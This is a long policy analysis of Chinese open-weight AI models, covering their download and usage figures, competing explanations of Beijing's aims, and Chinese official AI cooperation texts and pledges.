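# Chinese open-weight AI models as an instrument of Beijing's statecraft

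## What are open-weight models, and how far have Chinese ones spread?

An open-weight model is an artificial intelligence (AI) model whose developer publishes its weights, the numbers learned in training that determine its output, so that anyone can download and run it. Since January 2025, when the Hangzhou start-up DeepSeek released its R1 model, Chinese companies have published most of the strongest open-weight models. Developers now download Chinese models more often than American ones. The Chinese government has made open release a theme of its diplomacy. Analysts disagree about what Beijing wants from it and whether models that anyone can copy can give a government any influence.

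Most of the leading American models are closed. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, don't release the weights of their best models. Customers use these models through an app or an API, a paid online connection that lets their own software send requests and get answers.

Chinese officials and companies usually call their published models "open source", a looser use of the term than programmers are used to. *Beyond DeepSeek* (Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues, 2025), a Stanford University brief, notes that many people reserve the term for models whose developers also share the training data and training code, which few developers do. The Communist Party's newspaper, People's Daily (人民日报), says in *国产大模型引领全球开源生态 累计下载量突破100亿次* (2026) that for AI models "open source" mostly means open weights. Someone who has only the weights can run and alter the model but cannot rebuild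 it from scratch or check what went into it.

### One model, two routes to the user

Moonshot AI, a start-up in Beijing, announced its Kimi K3 model on 16 July 2026 and published the weights on 27 July. K3 has 2.8 trillion weights (developers usually say "parameters"), more than any earlier open-weight model. It can take in a million tokens (words or pieces of words) at once. Xinhua, the state news agency, reported in *China reshapes global AI landscape with trillion-parameter open-weight models* (2026) that at the end of July K3 was third in the overall ranking of the independent tester Artificial Analysis, behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

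A user can use K3 through Moonshot's API for about a third of what Anthropic charges for Claude Fable 5. The user's requests then go to a model running on servers that Moonshot chooses, and Moonshot can raise the price, change the model or close the account.

Or the user can download the file. From then on the model needs no connection to Moonshot. It works offline, the user's data stay on the user's machines, and Moonshot can neither observe the use nor take the file back. The user can train the model further on documents of their own, which produces a new model, a derivative. They can give the derivative another name and, where the licence allows, sell it. Most licences do allow a good deal: by Hugging Face's figures, as reported in TMTPost's (钛媒体) *全球开源AI大洗牌，中国开源模型加速崛起* in August 2026, more than 80% of Chinese models above 20 billion parameters carry fairly permissive terms. (Hugging Face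 is the New York company whose website is the main public library for such models.)

K3 is hard to run at home because its weights fill about 2.8 terabytes at one byte per parameter, well over a hundred times the memory of an ordinary laptop. Like most large Chinese models, it has a "mixture-of-experts" design, which divides the network into many parts and activates only a few of them for each token. This reduces computation, but the computer still needs access to all the weights. Many users of the biggest open models therefore turn to a hosting provider, a company that runs the downloaded model on its own servers and sells access to it. These users still pay for an API, but they can choose among competing sellers and need not buy from Moonshot.

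Moonshot published K3's weights, a technical report and key parts of the software used to train it, which is more than many developers offer. Xinhua's list of the released materials does not include the training data.

### The laboratories and their releases

Four Chinese developers come up often. DeepSeek and Moonshot are start-ups that each concentrate on a few large models. Z.ai, formerly Zhipu AI, makes the GLM models and began as a spin-off of Tsinghua University. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper for a commission that advises the US Congress, records that the US Commerce Department put Z.ai on its trade blacklist, the Entity List, in January 2025. Alibaba, the e-commerce and cloud company, makes Qwen and offers a wider range than the other three. It has published more than 460 models, from ones small enough to run on a phone or laptop to very large ones. More than a dozen other Chinese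 organisations also publish models, including Baidu, Tencent, MiniMax and Xiaomi.

Alibaba first published Qwen models in 2023, before any other large Chinese technology company had released its own language model to the public, according to China Daily (2026). At the time, many Chinese laboratories were still building on Llama, the open-weight model family from the American company Meta.

The change came with DeepSeek's R1, a model that worked through problems in steps before answering and came close to the best American systems. Its licence let anyone use, modify and redistribute it. Within days, the American chipmaker Nvidia had the largest one-day loss of value in US stock market history. Users liked R1 because it was free to adapt, fairly cheap to run and good enough for many jobs. Meinhardt and colleagues doubt that raw quality explains its popularity.

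Other Chinese companies followed quickly. Baidu, whose chief executive had been one of the country's loudest advocates of closed models, released its Ernie 4.5 models openly in June 2025. Hugging Face (2026) counted more than 100 Baidu releases on its platform in 2025, up from none in 2024, and eight- or ninefold increases for ByteDance and Tencent. In early December 2025, 22 models from five Chinese laboratories ranked above the best American open model, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, on Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare two answers without knowing which models wrote them.

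The models grew larger in 2026. Kimi K3 came out in July. Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B, released in August, was about a hundredth of K3's size but collected "likes" on Hugging Face faster than any model before it. Z.ai released GLM-5.3 on 4 September, and in November Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which People's Daily calls the largest open model in the world.

How close are these models to the closed American ones? Hugging Face's autumn review, published on 30 November 2026, puts the leading open models two to five months behind closed models with similar scores. The average hides a great deal, as the results in Phoenix's (凤凰网) *Hugging Face最新报告：中国模型领跑全球开源AI* (2026) make clear:

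| Test | Open models | Closed models |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE (software engineering), tasks solved | Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3: 69% each | Claude Fable 5: 70%; best model: 74% |
| DeepSWE, average cost of a task | GLM-5.3: $3.99 | Claude Fable 5: $13.41 |
| Terminal-Bench-Science (scientific work), score | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash: 13%; most others under 10% | GPT-6 Astra: 63% |

A buyer who chooses an open Chinese model for programming gives up very little and saves about two thirds of the cost, but the open models are not yet a substitute for closed ones in scientific research.

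### How many downloads?

Hugging Face's March 2026 review found that Chinese models had accounted for 41% of the site's downloads over the past year, more than models from any other country. Chinese media quote this figure more often than any other.

Other counts give very different shares, depending largely on which models they include. Meinhardt and colleagues cite a 17.1% share of all Hugging Face downloads between August 2024 and August 2025 for Chinese developers and 15.8% for American ones. The Decoder's *China wins the open model race* reports 44.2% and 27.9%, but only for popular new models. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) follows about 1,500 mainstream language models and leaves out image generators and other specialised types. In its data, Chinese models overtook American ones in late July 2025 and had 1.15 billion of 2.04 billion downloads, or 56%, by March 2026. About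 half of all Hugging Face downloads are of models by individuals or loose groups with no clear home country, and including them lowers every country's share. China is ahead of the United States in all three counts, so its lead looks solid, but the size of that lead looks uncertain.

Derivatives show which models developers choose to build on. Luong gives "over 100,000" for Qwen in March 2026, and Hugging Face's figure that month was more than 113,000. Hugging Face's summer review, as quoted by Constellation Research, counted 151,448, with 180 to 210 new ones a day. By the end of November the total had passed 170,000, roughly in line with that daily rate. *Alibaba AI models hit 3 billion downloads, passing Meta, Google* (Rai, 2026) reports that Alibaba claimed more than 300,000 derivatives in August. The gap may be largely due to definitions, because Hugging Face's own March figure rose from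 113,000 to over 200,000 when it included every model tagged with Qwen's name.

Some of this building happens in the United States. Most American open models above 100 billion parameters released in the first seven months of 2026 were versions of Chinese models that someone had trained further, compressed, converted to another format or adapted to particular chips, according to Tencent Technology's (腾讯科技) *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业”*, a summary of the same summer review. Compression and conversion take little work, so this is weaker evidence of American dependence than it sounds.

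On 21 November 2026, People's Daily reported that people worldwide had downloaded Chinese open models 10 billion times, and credited the figure to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology. A ministry official had already used the same figure four months earlier, on 20 July, according to Global Times' *Global downloads of China's open-source AI models exceed 10 billion* (2026).

The ministry's total is hard to reconcile with the other figures. Qwen's downloads across all platforms passed 3 billion in August. (Rai's article says Qwen reached that number in six months, but *Alibaba's Qwen becomes world's most downloaded open AI model* (2026), from China's trade promotion council, CCPIT, calls it cumulative. That fits better, because Qwen had 700 million downloads on Hugging Face by January and added about 2 billion there during the year.) In Lambert and Brand's data, Qwen makes up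 roughly four fifths of all downloads of language models from China. If that proportion held across all platforms, the total for these models in August would have been a little under 4 billion. The ministry is presumably also counting many other things, such as image and speech models, derivatives and repackaged copies. People's Daily prints the total without a method, so outsiders cannot check it.

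### What a download does and does not record

Hugging Face counts a download whenever a computer requests a model's files, even if no person is involved. Software companies run automatic tests that may download the same small model many times a day, and every download counts. The total also includes downloads by bots and repeat downloads by, for example, a student who deleted the file.

These habits favour small models. Among models of known size, those under 1 billion parameters account for 83% of all downloads in Hugging Face's history, and those above 100 billion for 1%, according to Tencent Technology's summary. Qwen's lead comes largely from small models. In February 2026 six small Qwen3 models drew 32.9 million downloads, about as many as all models from Z.ai, MiniMax, Mistral, Moonshot, Nvidia and OpenAI combined. A model like Kimi K3, which gets the headlines and worries American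 competitors, adds very little to a country's total downloads.

Download counts can also understate use. A bank that downloads a model once and runs it for 50,000 employees counts as one download, and so may a cloud company that serves thousands of customers from its own copy. Hugging Face's numbers also leave out downloads from ModelScope, a Chinese site with the same function. Lambert and Brand list most of these problems but still find that downloads move broadly in step with their other evidence. That makes downloads a reasonable guide to trends in use, but 10 billion downloads cannot be converted into a number of users.

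Because large and small models attract different numbers of downloads, Lambert and Brand also compare each model with others of its size. American models look much better by this measure. OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B and Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Super reached 17 to 20 times the benchmark for their class, while DeepSeek V3.2 and GLM 4.7 fell well short of it. Z.ai's later GLM-5.3 did better, reaching 3.39 times its benchmark a week after release, according to Interconnects' *Artifacts Hub*, a site that tracks open models.

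The best public measure of actual use comes from OpenRouter, a marketplace that routes customers' requests to hundreds of models and publishes how many tokens each one handles. Among the open models in its monthly top ten, the Chinese share rose from 2.8% to over 70% in 14 months, and reached 72.7% in January 2026. DeepSeek led with 31.1%, followed by Xiaomi with 27.2%. Qwen, which dominates downloads, was well behind, which suggests that people download small Qwen models to build with but pay to use other developers' large models.

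Chinese models also do well against closed ones on OpenRouter. Long (龙) reports in *占比达41%！中国开源模型下载量超越美国* that the six most popular models on the site in July 2026 were all Chinese, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 was seventh. In the week of 9 to 15 November, OpenRouter customers ran 119.1 trillion tokens through Chinese models, and People's Daily says these models had by then led the site for 29 weeks in a row.

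OpenRouter's customers are unusual, however, because they are mostly developers who want to switch easily between models and compare prices. Cheap models should do best among such customers. The figures also leave out companies that contract directly with OpenAI or Anthropic, and anyone running a model on their own machines. At Vercel, an American company that hosts web applications, open models from all countries handled nearly a third of AI requests in June 2026.

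OpenRouter is also small, handling about 17 trillion tokens a day (119.1 trillion a week). People's Daily puts daily use of AI models inside China at more than 500 trillion tokens, some thirty times as much. OpenRouter's totals by nationality also count a DeepSeek model's tokens as Chinese whether the model ran on DeepSeek's own servers or on those of an American hosting provider that had downloaded it.

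## How do analysts read Beijing's intentions?

Statecraft is a government's use of means such as diplomacy, trade, aid, law, technology and force to get what it wants from other countries. By that definition, open-weight models are an instrument of Chinese statecraft only if officials in Beijing use them, or encourage companies to use them, for some purpose abroad. The definition includes efforts that fail but not influence that no official planned.

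Analysts often conflate Beijing's intentions with the behavior of Chinese labs, partly because they use the word "China" for both. Luong writes that "China has opted to go all in" on open source, and in the next sentence that most Chinese labs publish their code and weights. The labs' releases are public, but it is much harder to find out who "opted" and why.

In its June report *Red Lines*, the Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2026), a Washington think tank, argues that wide adoption of Chinese AI gives the Communist Party leverage "even when no one in Beijing lifts a finger". This claim is about effects, and it could be true even if every lab had published its models for purely commercial reasons. Proving it would therefore not show whether Beijing had a plan.

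Five readings of Beijing's intentions were in circulation in the second half of 2026. They overlap, and several analysts hold more than one.

### A plan to make others dependent

Two US House committees make the firmest claim that Beijing is spreading open-weight models deliberately. The Homeland Security Committee and the Select Committee on China published a joint report on American companies' use of Chinese models on 20 November 2026. In Finding 4, they call open-weight distribution "a deliberate PRC [People's Republic of China] strategy to expand global dependence", backed by state policy and capital, and say that "the monetization phase has begun".

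The two Republican chairmen, Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, set out the overall argument in a foreword. They say companies build a foreign product into their own because it works well enough and sells at a price American competitors can't match. By the time Washington objects, removing it takes years and costs billions. They have Huawei's network equipment and DJI's drones in mind, and they think AI models are worse because a company can download a model, adapt it, rename it and pass it on inside another product without disclosing where it came from.

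The report also alleges that Chinese developers used proxy networks and fraudulent accounts to collect the outputs of American models and copy their abilities. It warns that the Chinese models are becoming dangerous in themselves. In September, an American developer reported that Z.ai's newest model could build complete cyberattack tools about as well as Mythos Preview, an American model that had seemed too dangerous for general release five months earlier. *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) counts 12 recommendations, including an American open-weight programme, a list of the AI components inside a product, and a ban on Chinese models in federal contract work.

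For the claim about intention, the foreword offers five pieces of evidence:

- The State Council, China's cabinet, called for an open-source AI ecosystem with "international influence".
- Researchers at a state academy described an approach that combines cheap technology exports with "high-stickiness ecosystem binding".
- Leading developers run heavy losses while state funds, state-owned shareholders and subsidised computing support them.
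- New licences require some large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements.
- Beijing has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to its most advanced models.

The academy researchers' phrase comes closest to stating a plan to create dependence, but they were describing a strategy and had no power to order one. The State Council asked for influence, which most governments want for their technology. State money shows that Beijing wants the labs to survive. One would expect any company that is losing money to tighten its licences.

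The reported restrictions can also be read the opposite way. *Beijing Grapples With Controlling Its Domestic AI Sector* (2026), a brief from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, attributes them to worry about what hackers can do with advanced models. Yet Mark Montgomery, a cybersecurity expert at the same foundation, told Smalley that China's leaders are trying to make the world depend on Chinese open models because American firms dominate the frontier.

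The committees' methods were better suited to questions other than Beijing's intentions. According to the House Select Committee on China's press release, *Joint Investigation Report* (2026), the inquiry focused on the models' origin, data and training, on possible copying from American models, and on how companies acquire them. Investigators obtained documents and briefings from Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the Cursor programming tool. These companies can explain why Americans choose Chinese models, but they have no special knowledge of decisions in Beijing. The press release's headline nonetheless describes China as trying to get American companies "addicted". The committees also received classified briefings and wrote a classified annex, so they may have evidence that outsiders can't judge.

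Sharma (2026), in *Open-Weight Diplomacy*, argues that users of China's free model weights would come to depend on the other things an AI service needs, such as chips, data centres and cloud software, which China sells. This is more plausible than dependence on the weights alone, since a supplier can only threaten to withhold something the customer still needs, and nobody can take back a downloaded file.

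Countries that adopt Chinese open models could also become bound to Chinese standards. *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (Cheung and Wang, 2026) quotes Zhang Huibin, a law professor in Chongqing, who expects such countries to "naturally accept the technical standards and governance norms" that accompany the models. He approves of this and calls it "using technology to carry rules". Like the academy researchers, he is a scholar writing about policy, and his article does not show that officials share the aim.

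In a variant of this reading, the Irregular Warfare Initiative's *Economic Warfare & Chinese AI* argues that Beijing aims to take away American labs' profits, and with them the money for the next generation of research. But *Why Is China Giving Away Its AI Models?* (Kotasthane, Pai and Reddy, 2026), a paper from the Indian think tank Takshashila, describes this as a familiar business tactic, in which a firm that can't beat a rival's product stops the rival from charging much for it. Falling prices at OpenAI would therefore not prove that there was a government plan.

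### A contest for users

Other analysts think Beijing mainly wants its models to be widely used. In *China Is Running a Different AI Race*, Osaji (2026) argues that Chinese leaders don't think the country with the most powerful model will necessarily win. They still invest in better models, but prioritize ones that are cheap, open and easy to export.

Much of Osaji's evidence concerns cost. The central government now controls where data centres go, because local governments had been building them with little idea of demand or power supply. It is connecting computing centres into a national network so that companies can use idle capacity, and it has moved heavy workloads to western provinces, where energy is easier to get. Developers have also designed models that need less computation. These changes have led to lower prices. Osaji gives about $1.71 per million tokens for Moonshot's Kimi K2.6,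 compared with $11.25 for OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

These facts show that Chinese AI is cheap, but they are weaker evidence that Beijing made it cheap to win foreign users. A government interested only in its own factories and hospitals would also want well-placed data centres and low electricity bills.

The policy documents Osaji cites are more direct evidence of foreign aims, though one of them doesn't support his reading. He cites the 2017 national AI plan as an endorsement of sharing open weights. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, points out that the plan was written days after Google researchers published the paper that led to today's language models, so its drafters could not have foreseen them. "Open source" then meant shared software and technology in general. The 2024 action plan on AI for developing countries and the 2025 "AI+" initiative, which Osaji also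 cites, are better evidence.

Some in the industry describe their aims in similar terms. Cherie Shi, a manager at the Chinese developer MiniMax, told The Washington Post (*In AI race vs US, China eyes victory in lower prices*) that many in Shanghai and Hangzhou now define the frontier by how many people use their models every day. One would expect a company selling a product to care about usage, and her comment does not establish what officials want.

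American researchers also increasingly see adoption as a contest, mostly without saying that Beijing designed it. Williams (2026), in *China's Open-Weight Challenge to U.S. AI Leadership*, warns that the American focus on frontier models could be losing ground to a cheaper, open alternative. Her warning is about the outcome and doesn't depend on what Beijing intended. Kyle Chan, a China specialist at Brookings, treats worldwide adoption as one of several races that China is running at once. Daniels and Dohmen (2026), in *Open Models, Soft Power, and the Spectrum of U.S.-China Artificial Intelligence Competition*, note that the American and Chinese governments' AI plans both call for open models. Official support for openness therefore can't be a sign of a distinctively Chinese design.

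Wanting people to use Chinese models is different from wanting them to depend on China. If an American hosting provider runs a DeepSeek model for American customers, an official who wants Chinese technology to spread has succeeded, but one who wants dependence has gained little, because the customers pay an American company and can change models next month. That official would much prefer the customers to use Alibaba's cloud.

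### A way round scarce chips

Cheung and Wang think Beijing supports open weights mainly as a deliberate response to China's shortage of computing power, which American export controls on advanced chips have made worse. Beijing can't match American spending on hardware, so it lets developers around the world improve the models. Publishing the weights also lets Chinese chipmakers adapt their products to the models, and Washington has no legal tool to stop the weights from spreading. Cheung and Wang think the strategy also serves Beijing's diplomacy in developing countries.

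The privacy professionals' association IAPP says open release saves Beijing from paying for everyone's computing. When a ministry in another country runs a Chinese model on its own machines, that country pays. Chan, more cautiously, told Scientific American that limited computing makes open release more attractive to Chinese labs, though the magazine adds that chip restrictions don't fully explain the labs' openness.

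Luong rejects the view that Chinese labs release open models because they are short of computing power. Kotasthane and colleagues quote her description of open release as "not a second-best adaptation to semiconductor export controls, but a coherent doctrine". They reject the shortage explanation too, based on which companies publish their weights. If shortage were the main cause, labs with little computing power would publish and well-supplied labs would not. But Alibaba, which has the largest cloud business in China, publishes the most.

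That objection weakens the idea that labs publish because they lack the machines to serve customers. It weakens Cheung and Wang's other points, about outside developers' improvements and the needs of Chinese chipmakers, much less, because a rich company's releases help with those too. Cheung and Wang also record exceptions to the pattern. ByteDance keeps its Doubao models closed, and Alibaba held back Qwen 3 Max.

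### A business decision that the state took up

*China and the US are Running a Different AI Race*, a newsletter by aiproem, comes to nearly the opposite conclusion from Osaji's article. It denies that governments are directing a "grand strategy" and argues that open release is "market-driven", following from the chips, capital and distribution available to Chinese companies. On this view, profits move to applications as the models they are built on become cheap commodities, and publishing the weights speeds up this shift. An analysis in Fortune (2026) similarly argues that tighter capital, limited access to high-end computing and a small pool of profits at home push Chinese firms towards openness and foreign customers.

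Kotasthane and colleagues find no evidence that the party-state contributed to DeepSeek's breakthrough. They think officials saw how well the world received the model, realised that open release could bring influence, and then decided to back it.

The Takshashila authors reach this view by comparing five explanations:

- Training is cheap enough that giving models away costs little.
- Strong open models bring China prestige.
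- Free models undercut American labs.
- State-directed capital lets companies absorb the losses.
- Wider use of AI creates demand for Chinese cloud services and energy equipment.

Some of these explanations conflict. If training is cheap, companies don't need state-directed capital to afford open release. The prestige explanation implies a conscious strategy, whereas the capital explanation describes companies overinvesting because money is easy to get, much as China's solar industry did, with no diplomatic purpose. The paper treats each explanation as containing some truth, and open release as likely to last because so many independent factors support it.

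Meinhardt and colleagues, writing for Stanford's AI institute, HAI, hold a compatible view. They say government support has been substantial, but that other causes also matter and the support may not continue.

Beijing was promising developing countries help with AI by October 2023, well before DeepSeek's R1 made Chinese models famous. Officials therefore already had diplomatic aims and an offer to make, and the companies then supplied a product people wanted.

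Companies have also changed how they release models for reasons that look commercial. A columnist in the Taipei Times (2026) noted in April that Alibaba had released its third closed model, and that openness brings prestige but does not pay for training. Webster thinks business reasons best explain why Alibaba offered its strongest Qwen 3.6 model only through an API. With Qwen 3.8, the company went back to publishing the weights of its top models, but asked outside hosting providers for a share of their revenue.

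### A policy still in the making

These accounts all describe Beijing's purpose as fairly steady, but Webster, a Stanford researcher who edits translations of Chinese technology policy, doubts that officials have settled how far to let openness go. In a speech in Shanghai in July, Xi Jinping encouraged open source but also asked for security and control. Webster concludes that the government embraces open models but "has not yet decided precisely how it will strike a balance".

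Alex Colville of the Australian Strategic Policy Institute thinks Xi's wording leaves room for retreat. Colville's *AI Under Heaven—01* notes that state media still use "open source" for things like chip designs, so Xi could keep his word even if the best models were no longer public. In July CNAS (2026) expected openness and security to become harder to reconcile as Chinese models improve, and cited a Reuters report that the Commerce Ministry had met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss curbs on foreign access. Around the same time, lab leaders told visitors from the Asia Society that they had felt no government pressure to close their models, according to the society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*. Both accounts could be true if officials were still consulting.

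Analysts differ mainly on how soon they expect access to Chinese models to tighten. In *The Looming Closure of China's AI Frontier*, Fedasiuk (2026) thinks the most powerful Chinese models are unlikely to stay free to download. Kotasthane and colleagues expect gradual restrictions from late 2028.

The newest limits come from a company, DeepSeek. *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) reports that the risk policy DeepSeek published on 3 December keeps its commitment to open weights but requires a separate approval for each release of weights. DeepSeek may therefore clear a model for its own website without ever releasing the weights.

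An unsettled policy is compatible with any of the motives above. For example, officials may be sure they want influence abroad but disagree about how much risk to accept for it.

### What would tell the readings apart?

Rising downloads, low prices and friendly speeches about sharing fit all five readings, so they don't help analysts choose among them. Evidence is more useful when it would be likely if one reading were true but surprising if that reading were false.

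| Reading | What we should see if it is right | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Plan for dependence | Officials tie models to Chinese clouds, chips or standards. Terms tighten once users have committed themselves, and access depends on a country's politics. | Beijing is content for foreign users to run the models on non-Chinese servers and to switch freely. |
| Contest for users | Officials judge success by the number of users and countries. They pay for training and support abroad and welcome use on anyone's servers. | Beijing gives up foreign users to protect a technical lead. |
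| Scarce chips | Labs short of computing power publish the most. Openness shrinks as Chinese chips become plentiful. | Well-supplied labs publish just as much, and continue after the shortage eases. |
| Business decision | Labs open and close models as their revenue requires. Policies differ between companies, and official support follows success. | Officials order or pay labs to publish against their commercial interest. |
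| Unsettled policy | Leaders and ministries send mixed signals. Controls arrive case by case, and a serious incident can change them. | A binding rule, for or against openness, survives the arrival of much stronger models. |

The difficulty of leaving Chinese suppliers is better evidence of China's leverage than of its aims. Users who find it hard to switch are dependent whether or not anyone intended it, and Beijing may have planned for dependence and failed where switching is easy. Instructions to labs, conditions on state money and differences in how China treats foreign governments are better evidence of its aims.

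The form of any future restriction would be especially informative. Suppose Beijing stopped the public release of the strongest models and then offered them to friendly governments, such as members of the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which 29 countries founded in Shanghai in July. That would be strong evidence for the dependence reading. Kotasthane and colleagues consider such a move possible and say it would turn access into "diplomatic currency". If officials instead blocked release to everyone because of hacking risks, security would be the simpler explanation. If a lab itself chose to close its best model and sold access to any customer who could pay, the decision would look commercial.

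## What has Beijing said and offered?

Between October 2023 and July 2026, Beijing set out its position on open-source AI in four main texts: a diplomatic initiative, a document from the State Council (China's cabinet), a speech by Xi Jinping and an action plan from the state planning agency. All four pair open source with help for developing countries. Even the State Council document, which has the most force inside China, does not require any company to publish a model's weights.

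### From a diplomatic suggestion to a cabinet document

Xi announced the Global AI Governance Initiative at the third Belt and Road Forum, a summit for countries in China's overseas infrastructure programme. Five days after the forum ended on 18 October 2023, China's ambassador to the UN sent the text to the Secretary-General (United Nations, *Letter dated 23 October 2023 from the Permanent Representative of China*, 2023).

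The English version of the *Global AI Governance Initiative*, which China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs published in 2023, calls for global collaboration to "make AI technologies available to the public under open-source terms". Right after that line, it objects to "exclusive groups" that obstruct other countries' AI and to "technological monopolies and unilateral coercive measures". Its closing paragraph asks for assistance to developing countries, "to bridge the gap in AI and its governance capacity". Washington had restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China a year earlier, so the text works as a protest against the United States as well as an appeal to poorer countries.

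The initiative is not binding. Beijing introduces its points with "we would like to suggest", addresses them to every government and sets no budget or deadline. Chinese officials could still use it at home. At a national standards meeting that November, Gao Lin, a bureau director at China's internet regulator, proposed treating it as a guiding framework for new standards, according to SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards work.

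In 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted by consensus a non-binding, Chinese-sponsored resolution on helping countries build up their AI capacity. The same year, Beijing published its action plan on AI for developing countries.

The text with real administrative weight is the *Opinions on Deepening the Implementation of the "Artificial Intelligence+" Initiative*, which China's State Council addressed to every provincial government and ministry in August 2025. Most of the document concerns the use of AI in Chinese factories, farms, schools and offices, but open source comes up in two places.

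In a short section on global cooperation, the State Council tells officials to treat AI as "an international public good", "push for AI technologies to be open-source and accessible", and help Global South countries "build up their AI capabilities". In a clause on the domestic foundations of AI, it says it wants an open-source community that is "open to the world" and asks officials to "develop internationally influential open-source projects and development tools".

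The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the Select Committee on China relied on that second clause when they wrote that the State Council had "explicitly directed" the building of an open-source ecosystem with "international influence". Their paraphrase is slightly stronger than the translation by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, which attributes the influence to particular projects and tools rather than to the ecosystem.

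The State Council's proposed measures are also mild, and the clause does not oblige any laboratory to release a model. The council wants a system for assessing and rewarding contributions to open-source AI, and it encourages universities to give students course credit for such work and recognise it in staff evaluations. It also calls for "support" for companies, universities and research institutes in finding new ways to use open source.

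The domestic goals, by contrast, are numerical. The State Council wants the newest smart devices and AI agents (programs that carry out tasks by themselves) to reach a penetration rate above 70% by 2027 and above 90% by 2030. It set no figure for open-source releases, foreign users or countries helped, so officials judged by this document will focus on the 70% target.

"Opinions" guide officials but don't bind companies as laws do. Here the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the planning agency, has to coordinate the work. ByteDance was still keeping its Doubao models closed a year later, as Cheung and Wang note, and the State Council itself tells regions and departments to adapt the policy to local conditions. *China's State Council Issues Strategic Guidance on AI*, an account by the American trade publication OODA Loop, claims that state firms, investors and researchers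 move "in lockstep" with such documents, which is too strong for open source.

A month after the Opinions, Beijing issued a version for foreign audiences, which Xinhua published as the *AI+ International Cooperation Initiative* (2025). Chinese officials presented it at a meeting on global development and tied it to the UN's 2030 development goals.

### Xi's speech and the action plan

On 17 July 2026 Xi opened WAIC, the World AI Conference held each July in Shanghai. He had never before spoken there in person. Xi (2026), in *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System*, made four points:

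- **Openness.** Governments should "encourage open source, openness, collaboration and sharing", so that all industries gain from AI.
- **Security.** AI must stay "secure and controllable", with laws, monitoring, early warning and emergency response. Countries should also oppose "overstretching the national security concept", a familiar Chinese complaint about American restrictions.
- **Culture.** AI should not erode the diversity of civilisations.
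- **Governance.** Countries should align their development strategies, rules and technical standards, with an important role for the UN. They should help the Global South with capacity building and "prevent creating new historical injustice in AI".

Xi devoted one sentence to open source and did not say who should publish what, how powerful the published models may be, or how long the practice should last. The sentence carries weight because Xi said it. In *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference*, published by the Stanford forum DigiChina, Samm Sacks, a China specialist who attended the conference, describes the leaders' speeches as careful signals that companies interpret and may profit from following. A laboratory that wanted to keep publishing could now cite Xi's speech, but so could a regulator that wanted more testing before release, since he also asked for control.

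Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China, another contributor to the forum, took Xi's speech as a sign that Beijing was not ready to give up open source, despite the cost of training and the growing risks. She also sees in the popularity of Chinese models a rare chance to "cultivate global dependency on the Chinese stack", meaning the chips, cloud services and software around the models, though Xi himself spoke of sharing and fairness.

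Xiaomeng Lu of Eurasia Group noted that Xi gave the risks of AI a prominent place in his speech, whereas Chinese leaders used to leave them to the end. She attributes the change partly to diplomacy. Chinese models are now near the frontier, and a country that wants to lead has to show foreigners that it shares their worries. Johanna Costigan, an editor at DigiChina, thinks people in Washington will dismiss the language about diversity and equality, but that it was meant for other countries, most of which have no frontier laboratory and fear being left out. She doubts that Beijing would hold to these principles when they conflict with its interests. For example, Taiwan is building its own language model to avoid relying on Chinese ones, and Beijing would be unlikely to support that in the name of cultural diversity.

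The NDRC and other departments published their Action Plan for AI Cooperation and Development on the same day. Xinhua's *AI Cooperation and Development Action Plan Released* (2026) lists eight initiatives: better data, wider access to computing power, a shared open-source ecosystem, more applications, training, common rules and standards, cooperation on safety, and AI for the common good.

The plan encourages countries to build international open-source communities together, within an ecosystem that is "open, inclusive, secure, and well-governed", in the words of China Daily's *China to step up global cooperation on AI* (2026). It also asks for more support for digital and AI capacity building in developing countries. LexisNexis China's *Action Plan for AI Cooperation and Development Released* (2026) adds that China will set up international platforms for industrial cooperation, which could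 matter commercially because companies meet foreign customers there.

The plan is an invitation to other governments, but it is closer to a list of jobs for the Chinese departments that signed it. The NDRC is already responsible for coordinating the AI+ policy. However, neither Xinhua nor China Daily mentions a budget, a deadline or a number of countries for any of the eight initiatives, and the figures came from Xi instead.

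### Training, centres and weather warnings

Xi made three specific promises in Shanghai. China will give developing countries 5,000 places in AI training courses and seminars over five years. It will develop AI application centres with six regional groups: the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN), the Arab League, the African Union, the Community of Latin American and Caribbean States, the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation and BRICS, a group of large emerging economies. It will also enable 30 countries to use Mazu, an AI weather-warning system.

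None of these is an offer of a model. Xi did not pledge to keep Qwen or DeepSeek free, and did not need to, since anyone in Nairobi or Jakarta could already download them. Many countries lack people who can use the models, and the training addresses that shortage. But the program is small. If China divided the 5,000 places evenly among the 134 members of the G77, the developing countries' bloc at the UN, each country would get about 37 over five years, or seven or eight a year. That could help a small country's weather service or digital ministry, but it will not produce a national AI industry.

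Giving a country Mazu differs from giving it model weights because a forecasting system needs fresh data every day and someone to maintain it. A country that bases its storm warnings on Mazu may therefore have a continuing relationship with the supplier. How close that is depends on who runs the system and where the data come from.

Chinese official accounts describe a fair amount of AI cooperation already carried out or under way, but nearly all of it predates the July promises. World Internet Conference (2026), the publication of a Beijing-based body, reported in June that China had held several workshops on AI development, governance and applications to carry out the UN resolution, and had started more in 2026. It also mentions local training and joint degree-style education programmes but gives no participation figures. China Daily (2026), in another version of the same article, cites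 5,300 hectares of precision farming in Mozambique's Gaza Province and a multilingual AI translation centre for ASEAN. The NDRC released ten case studies of Chinese AI cooperation abroad alongside its action plan, the third such annual collection.

These success stories come from China itself, and they don't show how the projects compare with what it had promised. Beijing's AI aid also extends beyond open models. The farms in Mozambique, for example, use drones and BeiDou, China's satellite navigation system. A country could accept that kind of aid or download Chinese models without doing the other.

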